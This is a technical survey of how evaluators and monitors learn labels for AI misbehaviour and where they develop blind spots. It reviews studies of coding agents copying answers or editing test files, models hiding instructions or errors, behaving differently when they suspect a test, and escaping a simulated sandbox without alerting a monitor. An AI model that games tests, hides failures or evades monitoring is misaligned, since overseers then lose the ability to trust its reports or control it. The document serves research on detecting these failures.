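
### Hidden tests as evidence of cheating

Developers also use hidden tests to label dishonesty. They show a coding agent some of the tests and hide the rest. An agent that copies the expected answers into its code should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones.

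*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) checked this label against human review. The study gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems, with the visible tests in a file the agents could read and edit. The hidden set held 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. For nine ambiguous problems, the tests contradicted the instructions or accepted only one of several valid answers. Fourteen submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test.

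| What the reviewers found | Clear problems | Ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 2 | 5 |
| A shortcut that doesn't solve the general problem | 3 | 0 |
| An honest attempt with a flaw | 4 | 0 |

On clear problems, the label wrongly indicated outright cheating in seven of nine cases, or in four of nine if shortcuts count as misconduct. Three of the four honest programs were too slow, and the other missed an unusual input. Each failed only one hidden test, so a rule requiring more failures might not have flagged them. On the ambiguous problems, every flagged agent had cheated, but some of those problems were almost impossible to pass without cheating.

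The label also missed three of five outright cheats on clear problems. It missed two because Claude Code had copied only some of the answers, so the submissions failed even the visible tests. In the third, Gemini altered the testing script but also submitted a correct program. The label also missed three of Claude's shortcuts, which passed every test, including the hidden ones. These counts are small, and there may be more misses because the researchers only spot-checked the submissions that no method had flagged.

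In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a similar mismatch between two checks proves that the model tampered with a file. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer. The researchers compare the test result with a separate check against the original problem. A model can pass the test and fail the separate check only by altering one of the files, not by making an honest mistake.

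Khalifa and colleagues say that in ordinary programming problems, passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't proof of cheating. For these problems they used the hidden tests as evidence rather than as the label, giving them to a language model along with the visible tests and the program and asking it to look for copied answers. The model's verdicts agreed moderately to substantially with human ones (a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

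The same study shows that a few bad labels can lead a model to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed their tests, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Qwen2.5-7B didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when it was first trained to imitate the filtered solutions, it cheated on 96% of problems after reinforcement learning. When the cheating examples were removed beforehand, its cheating rate stayed near zero.

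That experiment trained a policy, but the same labels could also mislead an evaluator. If nearly every recorded attempt that rewrites the test file is labelled "passed", an evaluator trained on those attempts would learn to score tampering as success. An error rate of 1.2% would barely lower its overall accuracy.

Developers can look for such errors before training. In Countdown-Code, simply comparing the files before and after an attempt reveals any tampering. *Veritas* (2026) lists other audits that researchers have applied to official tests, including having agents try to exploit the tests and having people relabel the results by hand. Even tests that pass such audits may leave out something the user wanted, and *Before the Rollout Ends* cites evidence of this gap as well as of false passes and false failures. A developer needs to audit a fixed set of labels only once, but if a policy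 later finds a new way to pass the tests, it will produce attempts that the audit did not cover.

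## Monitors trained on behaviour whose hidden cause is known

When a model fails a hidden test, it can be unclear whether the model cheated. Researchers avoid this doubt when they plant a bug or a secret instruction themselves, because they know the cause before the behaviour occurs. But in use, a monitor trained on such examples has to recognise behaviour whose cause nobody planted.

### Bugs that contractors inserted

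In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used planted bugs to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that reads a question and an answer written in code, then comments on the faulty passages. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, then described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

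The same contractor then rated four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made up of the contractor's own descriptions. The contractor recorded whether each critique pointed out the inserted bug and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. CriticGPT never saw the descriptions, but it faced only a computation gap, because the bug could be found by examining the code.

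The descriptions made the ratings more consistent. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique mentioned a known bug than on its other qualities. Without a known bug to refer to, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. McAleese and colleagues also trained some critics only on ratings of critiques of unaltered code, and those critics did far worse on both inserted and natural bugs. They suspect that the inconsistent ratings produced a worse reward model.

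Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. Part of this difference may come from the human reviewers, who did better on ChatGPT's own bugs. Those bugs were easier to find because the test set included only ones that a person had already caught.

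The comparison with ordinary ChatGPT is better evidence that the training transferred imperfectly. CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned to leave out many kinds of error that contractors rarely inserted. On natural bugs it could be less thorough than ChatGPT, until the researchers added a search step that favoured longer critiques. But ChatGPT had also had more training, and CriticGPT did better on both sets of bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount.

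CriticGPT's training partly generalised to errors that nobody had planted or noticed. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The comparison is loose, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and the critiques may have misled some contractors.

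The method gave no clear benefit on very hard errors. The researchers sampled many solutions to difficult competition problems until they had pairs in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors then tried to pick the one that passed, and comments from an early critic did not help them significantly.

### An observer inside the model it describes

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* uses a hidden instruction as the planted cause of the assistant's behaviour. The same network, Qwen3.6-27B, serves as both the assistant and an observer that answers questions about it. The observer can draw on everything the assistant computed. The assistant has no access to the questions or the observer's answers.

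In half of the observer's first 49,900 training examples, the assistant had a hidden trait. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 500 such traits, including answering in the tone of a disappointed museum educator. The researchers put each trait in the assistant's system prompt and collected five responses per trait. Haiku, given the trait, then wrote a question and an answer about each response, for example on whether it had followed the user's instructions. The researchers removed the system prompt, so the observer had to answer from the user's message and the response.

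For the other half, Haiku read five responses to the same prompt and wrote questions about what the assistant would do. Each answer had to fit at least four of the five responses. The observer saw only the prompt, so it had to predict behaviour that Haiku had already seen.

Some labels also quote the hidden samples by mistake, because Haiku wrote about all five hidden-trait responses at once. In 15.2% of those examples, its answer quotes at least 25 characters of text that is not in the response the observer sees but is in one of the other four. Training on such an answer teaches the observer to quote text it cannot see, much like the students that cited a solution they had never received.

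The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour that were not in its training. For sycophancy, they asked the assistant who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, phrasing the question in three neutral ways and sampling five answers to each. They kept the disputes on which its answer was stable, then added a user's opinion that contradicted that answer and sampled five more. If at least four of these matched the user's view, they counted the case as sycophantic. The observer saw a single conversation, in which the answer was often only "Yes" or "No", and had to tell whether the assistant would have answered differently without the user's opinion.

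| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same kind of training, but the assistant answers about itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained on general examples of honesty | 0.864 |
| GLM-5.3 reading the transcript, without special training | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle, a separate model that interprets activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
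| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The two outside models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, scored low despite being larger than Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers take this as evidence that access to the assistant's internals improves oversight.

### Whether missing information explains the difference

The results suggest that labels transfer only if the evaluator's input contains the information they are based on, though the scores for each kind of behaviour only partly support this. Inkling-Small's scores below come from its best run in the paper's appendix, where its mean is 0.663 rather than 0.684.

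| Behaviour | Observer | Inkling-Small | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a judgment to suit the user | 0.863 | 0.615 | 0.607 |
| Giving a false answer to a user with a harmful aim | 0.814 | 0.851 | 0.647 |
| Gaming software tests | 0.985 | 0.550 | 0.775 |
| Claiming to be human or to have run code | 0.984 | 0.627 | 0.562 |
| Letting irrelevant values affect an estimate | 0.890 | 0.673 | 0.645 |

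A one-word answer contains little evidence of sycophancy, because the label depends on what this particular assistant says when the user states no opinion. GLM-5.3, which did well overall, scored only 0.697 on a set of 400 sycophancy cases.

The two trained outside models scored close to guessing on false claims, even though they had the information they needed. An assistant that claims to be a real person does so in the transcript, where any reader can find it, and GLM-5.3 scored 0.995 on these cases without any special training. Something other than missing information must therefore explain the trained models' failure. Perhaps the training harmed them, or they had trouble with the unfamiliar format. On half of the questions about values and estimates, Inkling-Small always put less than 95% of its probability on the permitted answers.

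Inkling-Small did better than the observer on false answers to harmful questions. These were multiple-choice questions, mostly in chemistry and biology, and an outside model with knowledge of the subject can flag a wrong answer as a possible lie without access to the assistant's activations.

Even when predicting behaviour, the outside models may not face an information gap. The assistant's habits are the same in every case, so they count as a shared rule under the earlier distinction, and another model could learn them from enough examples. This is an inference from the set-up that the researchers did not test. The half of their data that concerns future behaviour covers about 5,000 prompts, which may be far too few to teach a model how Qwen responds to everything.

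Access to the internals was not enough either. When the researchers trained an activation oracle on the observer's first-stage data instead of its usual data, its mean AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.817 (both figures are for the assistant after observer training). The observer's lead disappeared when the monitors reasoned in writing and then stated a probability. After further training by reinforcement learning, the observer scored 0.823 and GLM-5.3 scored 0.822. The researchers think this is mainly because a stated percentage is coarser than the token probabilities they used for the table.

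A cleaner test is to change the input and keep the monitor the same. Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026), in *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, planted instructions in the system prompts of eight reasoning models and forbade the models to mention them. One harmful instruction was to promote a fictional investment product. A prompted language model tried to work out the harmful instruction without seeing the system prompt. On matched cases, it named the specific target in 80.6% when it read the reasoning and in 58.2% when it read only the final answer. The monitor had no special training for either input, so the difference comes from the input itself.

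The observer's comparison with the outside models is therefore weaker evidence for the rule than it appears. To measure the value of shared weights, researchers would need to compare each outside model before and after training, and show that training improved it on behaviour the transcript reveals.

### Which cases can get a label

All of these labels exist because somebody could plant the cause or check the behaviour. Write $s=1$ for a case in which this is possible. Training on such cases teaches the evaluator

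$$E[y|x,s=1],$$

while the developer wants $E[y|x]$ for the cases the evaluator will meet in use. The difference between them is the selection gap. An information gap comes from what is missing in the evaluator's input, but a selection gap comes from which cases have labels.

If the input determines the label, the two averages agree wherever training includes examples and can differ only on cases that training leaves out. The evaluator's score on those cases depends on how it generalises. Suppose 95% of cases can be labelled and an evaluator judges 99% of them correctly. Its accuracy over all cases could be anywhere from 94.05% to 99.05%, and no test on labelled cases can narrow that range.

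If the input doesn't determine the label, the average label for the same kind of input can differ between training and use. Suppose leaving a file open is sometimes a bug and sometimes harmless, and contractors rarely insert this bug, so it is the planted fault in 20 of the 1,000 programs in their data that leave a file open. An evaluator trained to predict the planted fault learns to give such programs a score of 0.02. If leaving the file open is a bug in 300 of 1,000 such programs that ChatGPT writes, the correct score for those programs is 0.30. CriticGPT may have learned to omit rarely inserted errors for a similar reason, although its training used ratings of critiques rather than labels of this kind.

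Planted misbehaviour can also be unusually easy to detect. In the study of hidden instructions, the monitor detected harmful instructions better than harmless ones for all eight models. The harmful instructions also conflicted with the expert character the model was playing. When the researchers varied harm and conflict separately and analysed them together, conflict rather than harm explained the difference in detection. A model with a hidden aim that suits its role might therefore be harder to catch than these tests suggest.

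In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) measured how well training on some sources of labels transfers to others. They collected eleven public datasets on reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a test or scoring rule without doing the intended task. Using six of these, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on five at a time and tested it on the sixth. The scores are AUROC, averaged over three training runs.

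| Source left out | How the hacking arose | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jozdien | Prompted | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| MALT | Mixed | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Countdown-Code | Unprompted | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| TRACE | Prompted | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| Matonski | Prompted | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| School of Reward Hacks | Prompted | 0.869 | 0.729 |

The average rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but without the Jozdien dataset it would have fallen slightly. Both the largest gain and the largest loss came from prompted examples, so whether somebody planted the behaviour doesn't by itself predict how well the training transfers. Training also made some errors much more confident, and the average log loss rose from 0.550 to 1.373 even though the ranking improved.

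A test on sources used in training would have hidden these problems. When Quan and colleagues used all six sources for both training and testing, with different prompts in each, the AUROC was 0.997. Training on multiple-choice questions about similar behaviour gave 0.999 on new questions of that kind, but lowered the score on open-ended responses from 0.783 to 0.492, which is no better than guessing.

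Qwen 3.5 Flash, a stronger model given only a prompt, did better than the trained model, averaging 0.943 over the same six sources. It and three other untrained detectors were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two sources in which agents use tools over many steps, than on the other four. MALT and TRACE also differ from the others in length, format and labelling method, so tool use may not be the cause. But they resemble the work of deployed agents more than short written answers do.

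In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted the fault in the judge instead of the policy. They trained a small policy on a language model's rubric scores and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. They recorded the bonus separately, so they could estimate when the policy began to exploit it, as it did in six of eight runs. Detectors then had to find that point in the training logs without seeing the bonus.

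A monitor that examined 16 checkpoints one at a time missed three of the six runs, and seeing the total scores did not reduce the misses. An agent that could compare early and late responses and run its own calculations found all six. General coding agents with the same logs also found all six, though they were less precise about when the exploitation began. Comparing responses over time gave the agents evidence that the monitor lacked, because a response that praises itself may look harmless alone, and the problem becomes clear only when such responses grow more common.

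This result doesn't measure whether labels transfer, because Wang and colleagues prompted their detectors rather than training them. The planted biases were also simple and came one at a time, while a real judge can have many overlapping ones. The true starting points were uncertain too. In one run, reasonable definitions of the start differed by up to 142 steps.

### Reporting what the overseer would believe

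In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how an evaluator trained only on cases people can check would behave on cases they can't. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor model forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and a reporter model uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they can determine the correct answer themselves.

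Two different reporters would fit all of those cases. One translates what the predictor represents about the diamond, and the other outputs what a person watching the camera would believe. Let $x$ be the predictor's internal state, $t(x)$ the true answer and $b(x)$ the person's belief. In every correctly labelled case $t(x)=b(x)$, so both reporters have the same training loss. They disagree when a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor's state may represent the theft, but the second reporter still reports that the diamond is safe.

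The argument needs four premises. The predictor's state must contain the true answer, and also enough information to work out what the person believes. The true answer and the person's belief must agree in every labelled case. Nothing else about the training may reliably favour the reporter that translates. If all four hold, the labels do not determine which reporter the developer gets. This is a selection gap without an information gap, since the reporter has more information than the person who labels its answers.

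One reply is to give the overseer more information. A researcher could stage a theft, put a picture in front of the camera and label the diamond as gone. This label would penalise a reporter that predicts what someone who sees only the camera would believe. But it would still fit a reporter that predicts what someone who also knows about the staged theft would believe. Christiano and colleagues make the same objection to better-equipped overseers in general, because even they may miss some tampering. An inference from this objection, which their report does not make, is that planting labels can rule out a reporter that imitates a less informed overseer, but not one that imitates the overseer who made the labels.

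Another reply is that training may favour direct translation because imitating a person's reasoning is complicated. This could be true in many systems, but Christiano and colleagues answer that translation might be complicated too if the predictor describes the world in terms very different from human ones. A penalty on complexity or computing time could then favour the imitator.

They also do not claim that ordinary training would produce the imitator. They were looking for a method that works even in unfavourable cases, so their argument shows only that the failure is possible. How often it would happen is an empirical question.

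The introspective observer gives limited evidence on this. Its success at detecting sycophancy shows that a model can learn to recognise behaviour that a single transcript barely reveals. But the researchers acknowledge that it may have learned only to model the assistant's outward behaviour, not to report the assistant's internal states. Their tests could not show whether the observer reports the truth or only what a well-informed overseer would conclude, because every test case needed a label and the overseer had enough information to determine each label.

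### Labels from tests that the model may recognise

Many labelled cases come from tests, where researchers can plant an instruction or a temptation. This creates another selection problem if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the institute's findings from testing models before release. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

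The Chinese-language article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that AISI also found models sometimes changing their behaviour depending on whether anyone was monitoring them. A model that thinks it may be in a test may still behave as it would in ordinary use, but if its good behaviour in tests depends on that suspicion, the labels will make misbehaviour look rarer than it is.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and in 0.5% when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of 1,000 trials, researchers can expect about 10 cases of misbehaviour. If it suspects a test in only 20% of 1,000 real tasks, they can expect about 41. An evaluator that can't distinguish the trials from real use would learn a score about four times too low for real use. These figures are invented.

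Researchers can instruct a model to misbehave instead of waiting for it to do so. In one AISI experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

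The labels in such an experiment are certain, but the model's refusals affect which cases are labelled. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, and the 45% figure excludes those runs. A monitor trained on the remaining attempts would learn from escapes the model agreed to make when told to. A model that escaped for its own reasons might do so in other situations and by other methods, for which the experiment provides no labels.

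## How missing information becomes a systematic blind spot

An evaluator can learn from accurate labels, reach the best scores its input allows, and still reward the wrong behaviour once the policy changes. This happens when the policy produces more cases that look like the good ones in the training data but are worse.

Let $C$ be a class of cases, for example all coding attempts in which the agent discarded its error messages. With $f(x)$ for the evaluator's score and $y$ for the label, the evaluator's bias on the class is

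$$b(C)=E\big[f(x)-y\,\big|\,C\big].$$

The class is a blind spot if this bias is further from zero than a tolerance the developer sets, such as 0.25. The description of the class can use facts the evaluator lacks, but it can't use the label or the score. If it could, every imperfect evaluator would have a blind spot, namely "the failures it overrates".

Averaging reduces random errors but not bias. If an evaluator's scores for a class of cases are each off by 0.3 in either direction at random, their average over 100 cases is typically off by about 0.03, whereas a bias of 0.3 leaves the average off by 0.3 however many cases are included.

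A blind spot is also different from low accuracy. The ideal evaluator in the earlier coding example judged 82% of attempts correctly. An evaluator that started with the correct verdict every time but reversed it in a random 18% of cases would be equally accurate. It would give working code an average score of 0.82 and broken code 0.18, whatever the log looked like. Its bias would never exceed 0.18 on any class, and a policy could raise its average score only by writing more working code. A highly accurate evaluator can still have a blind spot. If it is always wrong on a class that makes up 1% of cases and right on everything else, it is 99% accurate, but its accuracy falls to 50% when a policy moves half of its attempts into that class.

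### The same evaluator after the policy changes

In the coding example, the evaluator gave clean logs 0.9 and messy logs 0.3. Suppose a developer uses those scores to train the agent, and the agent learns to discard its warnings and error messages while the quality of its code stays the same. All 1,000 logs then look clean.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that work | 660 | 660 |
| Average score | 0.66 | 0.90 |
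| Failures the evaluator accepts | 60 of 340 | 340 of 340 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 66% |
| Average squared error | 0.138 | 0.282 |

The evaluator hasn't changed, and every label it learned from was correct. But 400 of the clean logs would have been messy if the agent had kept its messages, and the training data contained no such attempts. Only 120 of those 400 attempts work, so their average label is 0.3, but the evaluator gives them an average score of 0.9. The bias is 0.6, well beyond the tolerance.

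Every attempt now gets 0.9, so the reward no longer gives the agent any reason to write working programs.

For an ideal evaluator trained on the outputs of an old policy $\pi_0$, the bias on cases with input $x$ under a new policy $\pi$ is

$$b_\pi(x)=E_{\pi_0}[y|x]-E_{\pi}[y|x].$$

If the new policy leaves the average label for each input unchanged, the bias is zero for every input, however large the information gap. In the example, though, the average label for a clean log fell from 0.9 to 0.66.

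### A person who judges from the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed a related problem in which the person who compares attempts sees only part of what happened. Let $s$ be everything that happened in an attempt, $O(s)$ the part the person observes, and $G(s)$ the attempt's true value to that person. The person has a belief $B(s'|o)$, the probability they give to each possible course of events $s'$ after observing $o$. They judge an attempt by its expected value under this belief:

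$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\,\big|\,O(s)\big)\,G(s').$$

The person usually prefers the attempt with the higher expected value, because their choices follow the same $\sigma$ curve as the pairwise loss. Lang and colleagues show that ordinary training on enough of these choices recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to a constant, instead of $G$. A policy trained on the resulting reward model maximises $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over its attempts, but the person wanted it to maximise $J(\pi)$, the average of $G$.

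The overestimation error of an attempt is $\max(0, G_{\text{obs}}-G)$, and the underestimation error is $\max(0, G-G_{\text{obs}})$. Their averages over a policy's attempts are $\bar E^{+}(\pi)$ and $\bar E^{-}(\pi)$. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two kinds of failure. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher $\bar E^{+}$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than a reference policy. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower $\bar E^{-}$ but also a lower $J$ than the reference policy, meaning that the person underestimates its attempts less but gets less from them. Neither definition depends on the policy's intent.

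Their main theorem (4.5) concerns a policy that is best according to $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not according to $J$, and compares it with one that is best according to $J$ but not according to $J_{\text{obs}}$. If observations are deterministic, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the fact that overestimation minus underestimation is always $G_{\text{obs}}-G$. Averaged over a policy's attempts, this becomes

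$$\bar E^{+}(\pi)-\bar E^{-}(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi).$$

The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for it. This larger difference requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

The main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on its chips. The person sees only the log.

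| After installing the drivers | What the log shows | True value |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Both successes | 11 |
| The agent stops | Drivers only | 1 |
| CUDA fails openly | Drivers and an error | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent discards the error | Drivers only | −4 − $r$ |

The number $r$ measures how much the person dislikes a hidden failure. A log that mentions only the drivers is ambiguous. If the person thinks there is a probability $p_H$ that the agent hid a failure, the log looks worth $1-p_H(5+r)$ to them. An open failure looks worth −4. Hiding therefore looks better than failing openly when

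$$p_H<\frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r=5$, the threshold is one half. Suppose CUDA installs half the time and $p_H$ is 0.2. An agent that tries to install it and leaves errors visible is worth 3.5 on average, and looks it. An agent that discards errors looks worth 5 but is worth only 1, so training selects that agent, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

A more suspicious person prevents this but can cause overjustification instead. Suppose CUDA installs only 20% of the time. The best policy is then to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. If $p_H$ is 0.6, stopping looks worth −5 to the person, because it leaves the same log as a hidden failure. An open attempt at CUDA is worth −1 and looks worth −1, so training selects it. The agent attempts CUDA even though the attempt isn't worthwhile, because the error message shows that it hid nothing. Lang and colleagues prove that when the chance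 of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion leads training to the best policy.

In another of their examples, the agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The usual command prints a message only if NumPy fails to install. A "verbose" option also reports success, in a long log that the person would prefer not to read. Let $p$ be the chance that NumPy installs, $r$ the cost of the long log, and $p_D$ the probability the person gives to a silent success when the log doesn't mention NumPy. The agent learns to skip NumPy altogether if

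$$p_D>\frac{p(6-r)-1}{5},$$

and to print the long log if $p_D$ is lower. With $p=0.8$ and $r=1$, the threshold is 0.6. A person with $p_D=0.9$ values skipping at 5.5, although it is worth 1, while the quiet installation they wanted is worth 4.8. A person with $p_D=0.3$ gets the long log, worth 4. The quiet installation never wins, because skipping NumPy produces the same silent log without the risk of a visible error.

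In simulations, the agent switched from one behaviour to the other exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and did so with four exceptions in the NumPy example. Lang and colleagues also tested a training method that was given the person's exact beliefs. It found the best policy in three of four test settings, while ordinary training found it in none. In the fourth setting, the agent trained with those beliefs still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppresses errors, so the person's choices don't reveal how much they value each of those two outcomes.

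### From a person's belief to a trained evaluator

The person in this analysis gives misleading labels because they can't see everything. With privileged information, the overseer sees everything and gives good labels, but the evaluator sees only part. The theorem applies here too, though this is an inference from the theorem and not a published result.

Suppose the old policy $\pi_0$ produced the training attempts, and the overseer labelled each with its true value $G(s)$. The evaluator sees only $o=O(s)$, so it learns the average label among attempts that look the same:

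$$f(o)=\sum_{s'}P_{\pi_0}(s'|o)\,G(s').$$

This is the formula for $G_{\text{obs}}$, with the old policy's actual frequencies in place of the person's belief. The evaluator therefore scores attempts like a person who knows exactly how the old policy behaved but does not know that it has changed. Training a new policy on these scores maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$ for that fixed belief.

In the coding example, the average overestimation and underestimation errors were both 0.138 under the old policy, so they cancelled. After the agent learned to discard its messages, overestimation rose to 0.306 and underestimation fell to 0.066. The difference, 0.24, is the gap between the average score of 0.90 and the 66% of attempts that work. The score and the overestimation both rose, so this is deceptive inflation, even though nobody made a labelling mistake.

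Overjustification can also happen with a trained evaluator. Suppose most of the old policy's successful attempts ended with a full run of the project's tests. A better agent that has corrected a spelling mistake in a comment may then run the full tests anyway, because the evaluator would give a lower score to a transcript without them. If the run uses up time the agent needed for the rest of the task, the developer gets a more convincing transcript but less working code.

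The theorem is very general, which also makes it weak. Its proof never uses the fact that $G_{\text{obs}}$ comes from a belief, so the same identity holds for any scoring rule on the same scale as $G$. Any rule that scores a worse policy above a better one must overrate the worse policy more, or underrate it less. The formula for the trained evaluator also shows that these errors occur on inputs whose average label has changed since the old policy produced the training data.

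### Whether the assumptions hold

Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always produce the same observation. They need this assumption because they train on comparisons. If observations are random, as when a log sometimes loses lines, the scores that fit the comparisons are no longer the average of what the person would have thought. An evaluator trained with squared error or cross-entropy on right-or-wrong labels doesn't need the assumption, because it learns the average label directly.

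For a reward model trained on pairs, a similar problem arises even when observations are deterministic. As an invented example, suppose an attempt is worth 1 in 80% of cases and −10 in the other 20%, and the reward model can't tell these cases apart. An overseer who sees the true value compares it with an attempt worth 0. The first attempt is worse on average, with a mean value of −1.2, but the overseer prefers it with probability 0.73 in the good cases and almost never in the bad ones, which is 58% overall. The standard pairwise loss therefore gives it a score 0.34 higher than the attempt worth 0. A comparison shows which attempt is better but little about how much better, so rare disasters count for too little. Pairwise training can therefore create a blind spot before the policy changes at all.

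The argument also assumes that the evaluator stays fixed while the policy changes. Lang and colleagues prove that if the human evaluator knows the current policy exactly and reasons correctly about it, then $J_{\text{obs}}=J$, essentially because averaging the group averages gives the overall average. This is a serious objection to the argument, since a developer who keeps retraining the evaluator on the policy's latest outputs comes closer to this situation.

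An evaluator whose scores are right on average can still be wrong about individual cases. An evaluator retrained after the agent learned to discard its messages would give every log 0.66, the correct average, and at a threshold of 0.5 would still accept all 340 failures. Matching the evaluator to the current policy also doesn't remove the reward for changing that policy. In the example, the average score and the average label were both 0.66 under the old policy, but discarding messages still raised the score by 0.24. To remove that incentive, the evaluator would have to account for the change as soon as the policy made it.

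Finally, the policy must be able to influence what is hidden from the evaluator, or have some information about it. Otherwise it can't change the average label among cases that look the same to the evaluator. For example, training can't make a model better at guessing a stranger's birthday, so the evaluator's score of 1/365 for each guess stays correct. But a model that has the birthday could deliberately give a wrong date, and an evaluator without the birthday couldn't detect the error.

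Missing information can become a systematic blind spot even when the policy only knows that information and can't influence it, as another example from Lang and colleagues shows. A process starts at random in one of several states, which the policy can see but the person can't always tell apart. After a bad start, the policy gives up some reward to hide it by taking a route that would also fit a better start, and after a good start, it may give up reward to prove how it began.

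If an agent sometimes uses a command that prints fewer errors, and those transcripts score higher, training makes that command more common, even if the agent doesn't understand why they score higher. But training can only reinforce behaviour that the agent occasionally tries. If the old policy had often discarded its messages, the training labels would already reflect this, and clean logs would score lower than 0.9. The greatest risk therefore comes from behaviour that is rare in the labelled data but easy for the policy to discover.

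### Choosing outputs instead of training on the scores

Choosing among finished outputs is safer than training in one respect. If a developer keeps the attempt with the highest score, the choice depends only on what the evaluator can see, so it can't change the success rate among attempts that look alike to the evaluator. In the original coding example, a developer who always picked a clean log would get working code 90% of the time, which matches the score. Real evaluators make mistakes, though, and picking the highest score favours attempts that they overrate.

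Selection leaves behind mostly the failures that the evaluator can't detect. Suppose a monitor catches 950 of 1,000 harmful transcripts, and the other 50 all use a method it can't detect. A developer removes everything the monitor flags and trains the next model on the rest, so all the harmful examples in the new training data use that method. If the next model misbehaves in the same way, the monitor won't flag it, and the developer may conclude that the problem is solved. The same thing happens whenever the same monitor filters the training data and checks the resulting model.

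### Experiments with people who had little time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on imperfect rewards makes wrong outputs harder for people to detect. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. Another wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, because people who checked such programs tended to write only a few simple tests. Paid evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

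| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. The table covers only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from how the wrong outputs looked. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't trying less hard.

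Many of the wrong programs passed every test an evaluator thought to write. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to read. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave correct outputs more often and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

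The training also produced errors that a known detection method missed. A probe did little better than guessing on the programs in this study, though similar probes had detected deliberately planted faults in another model's code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993.

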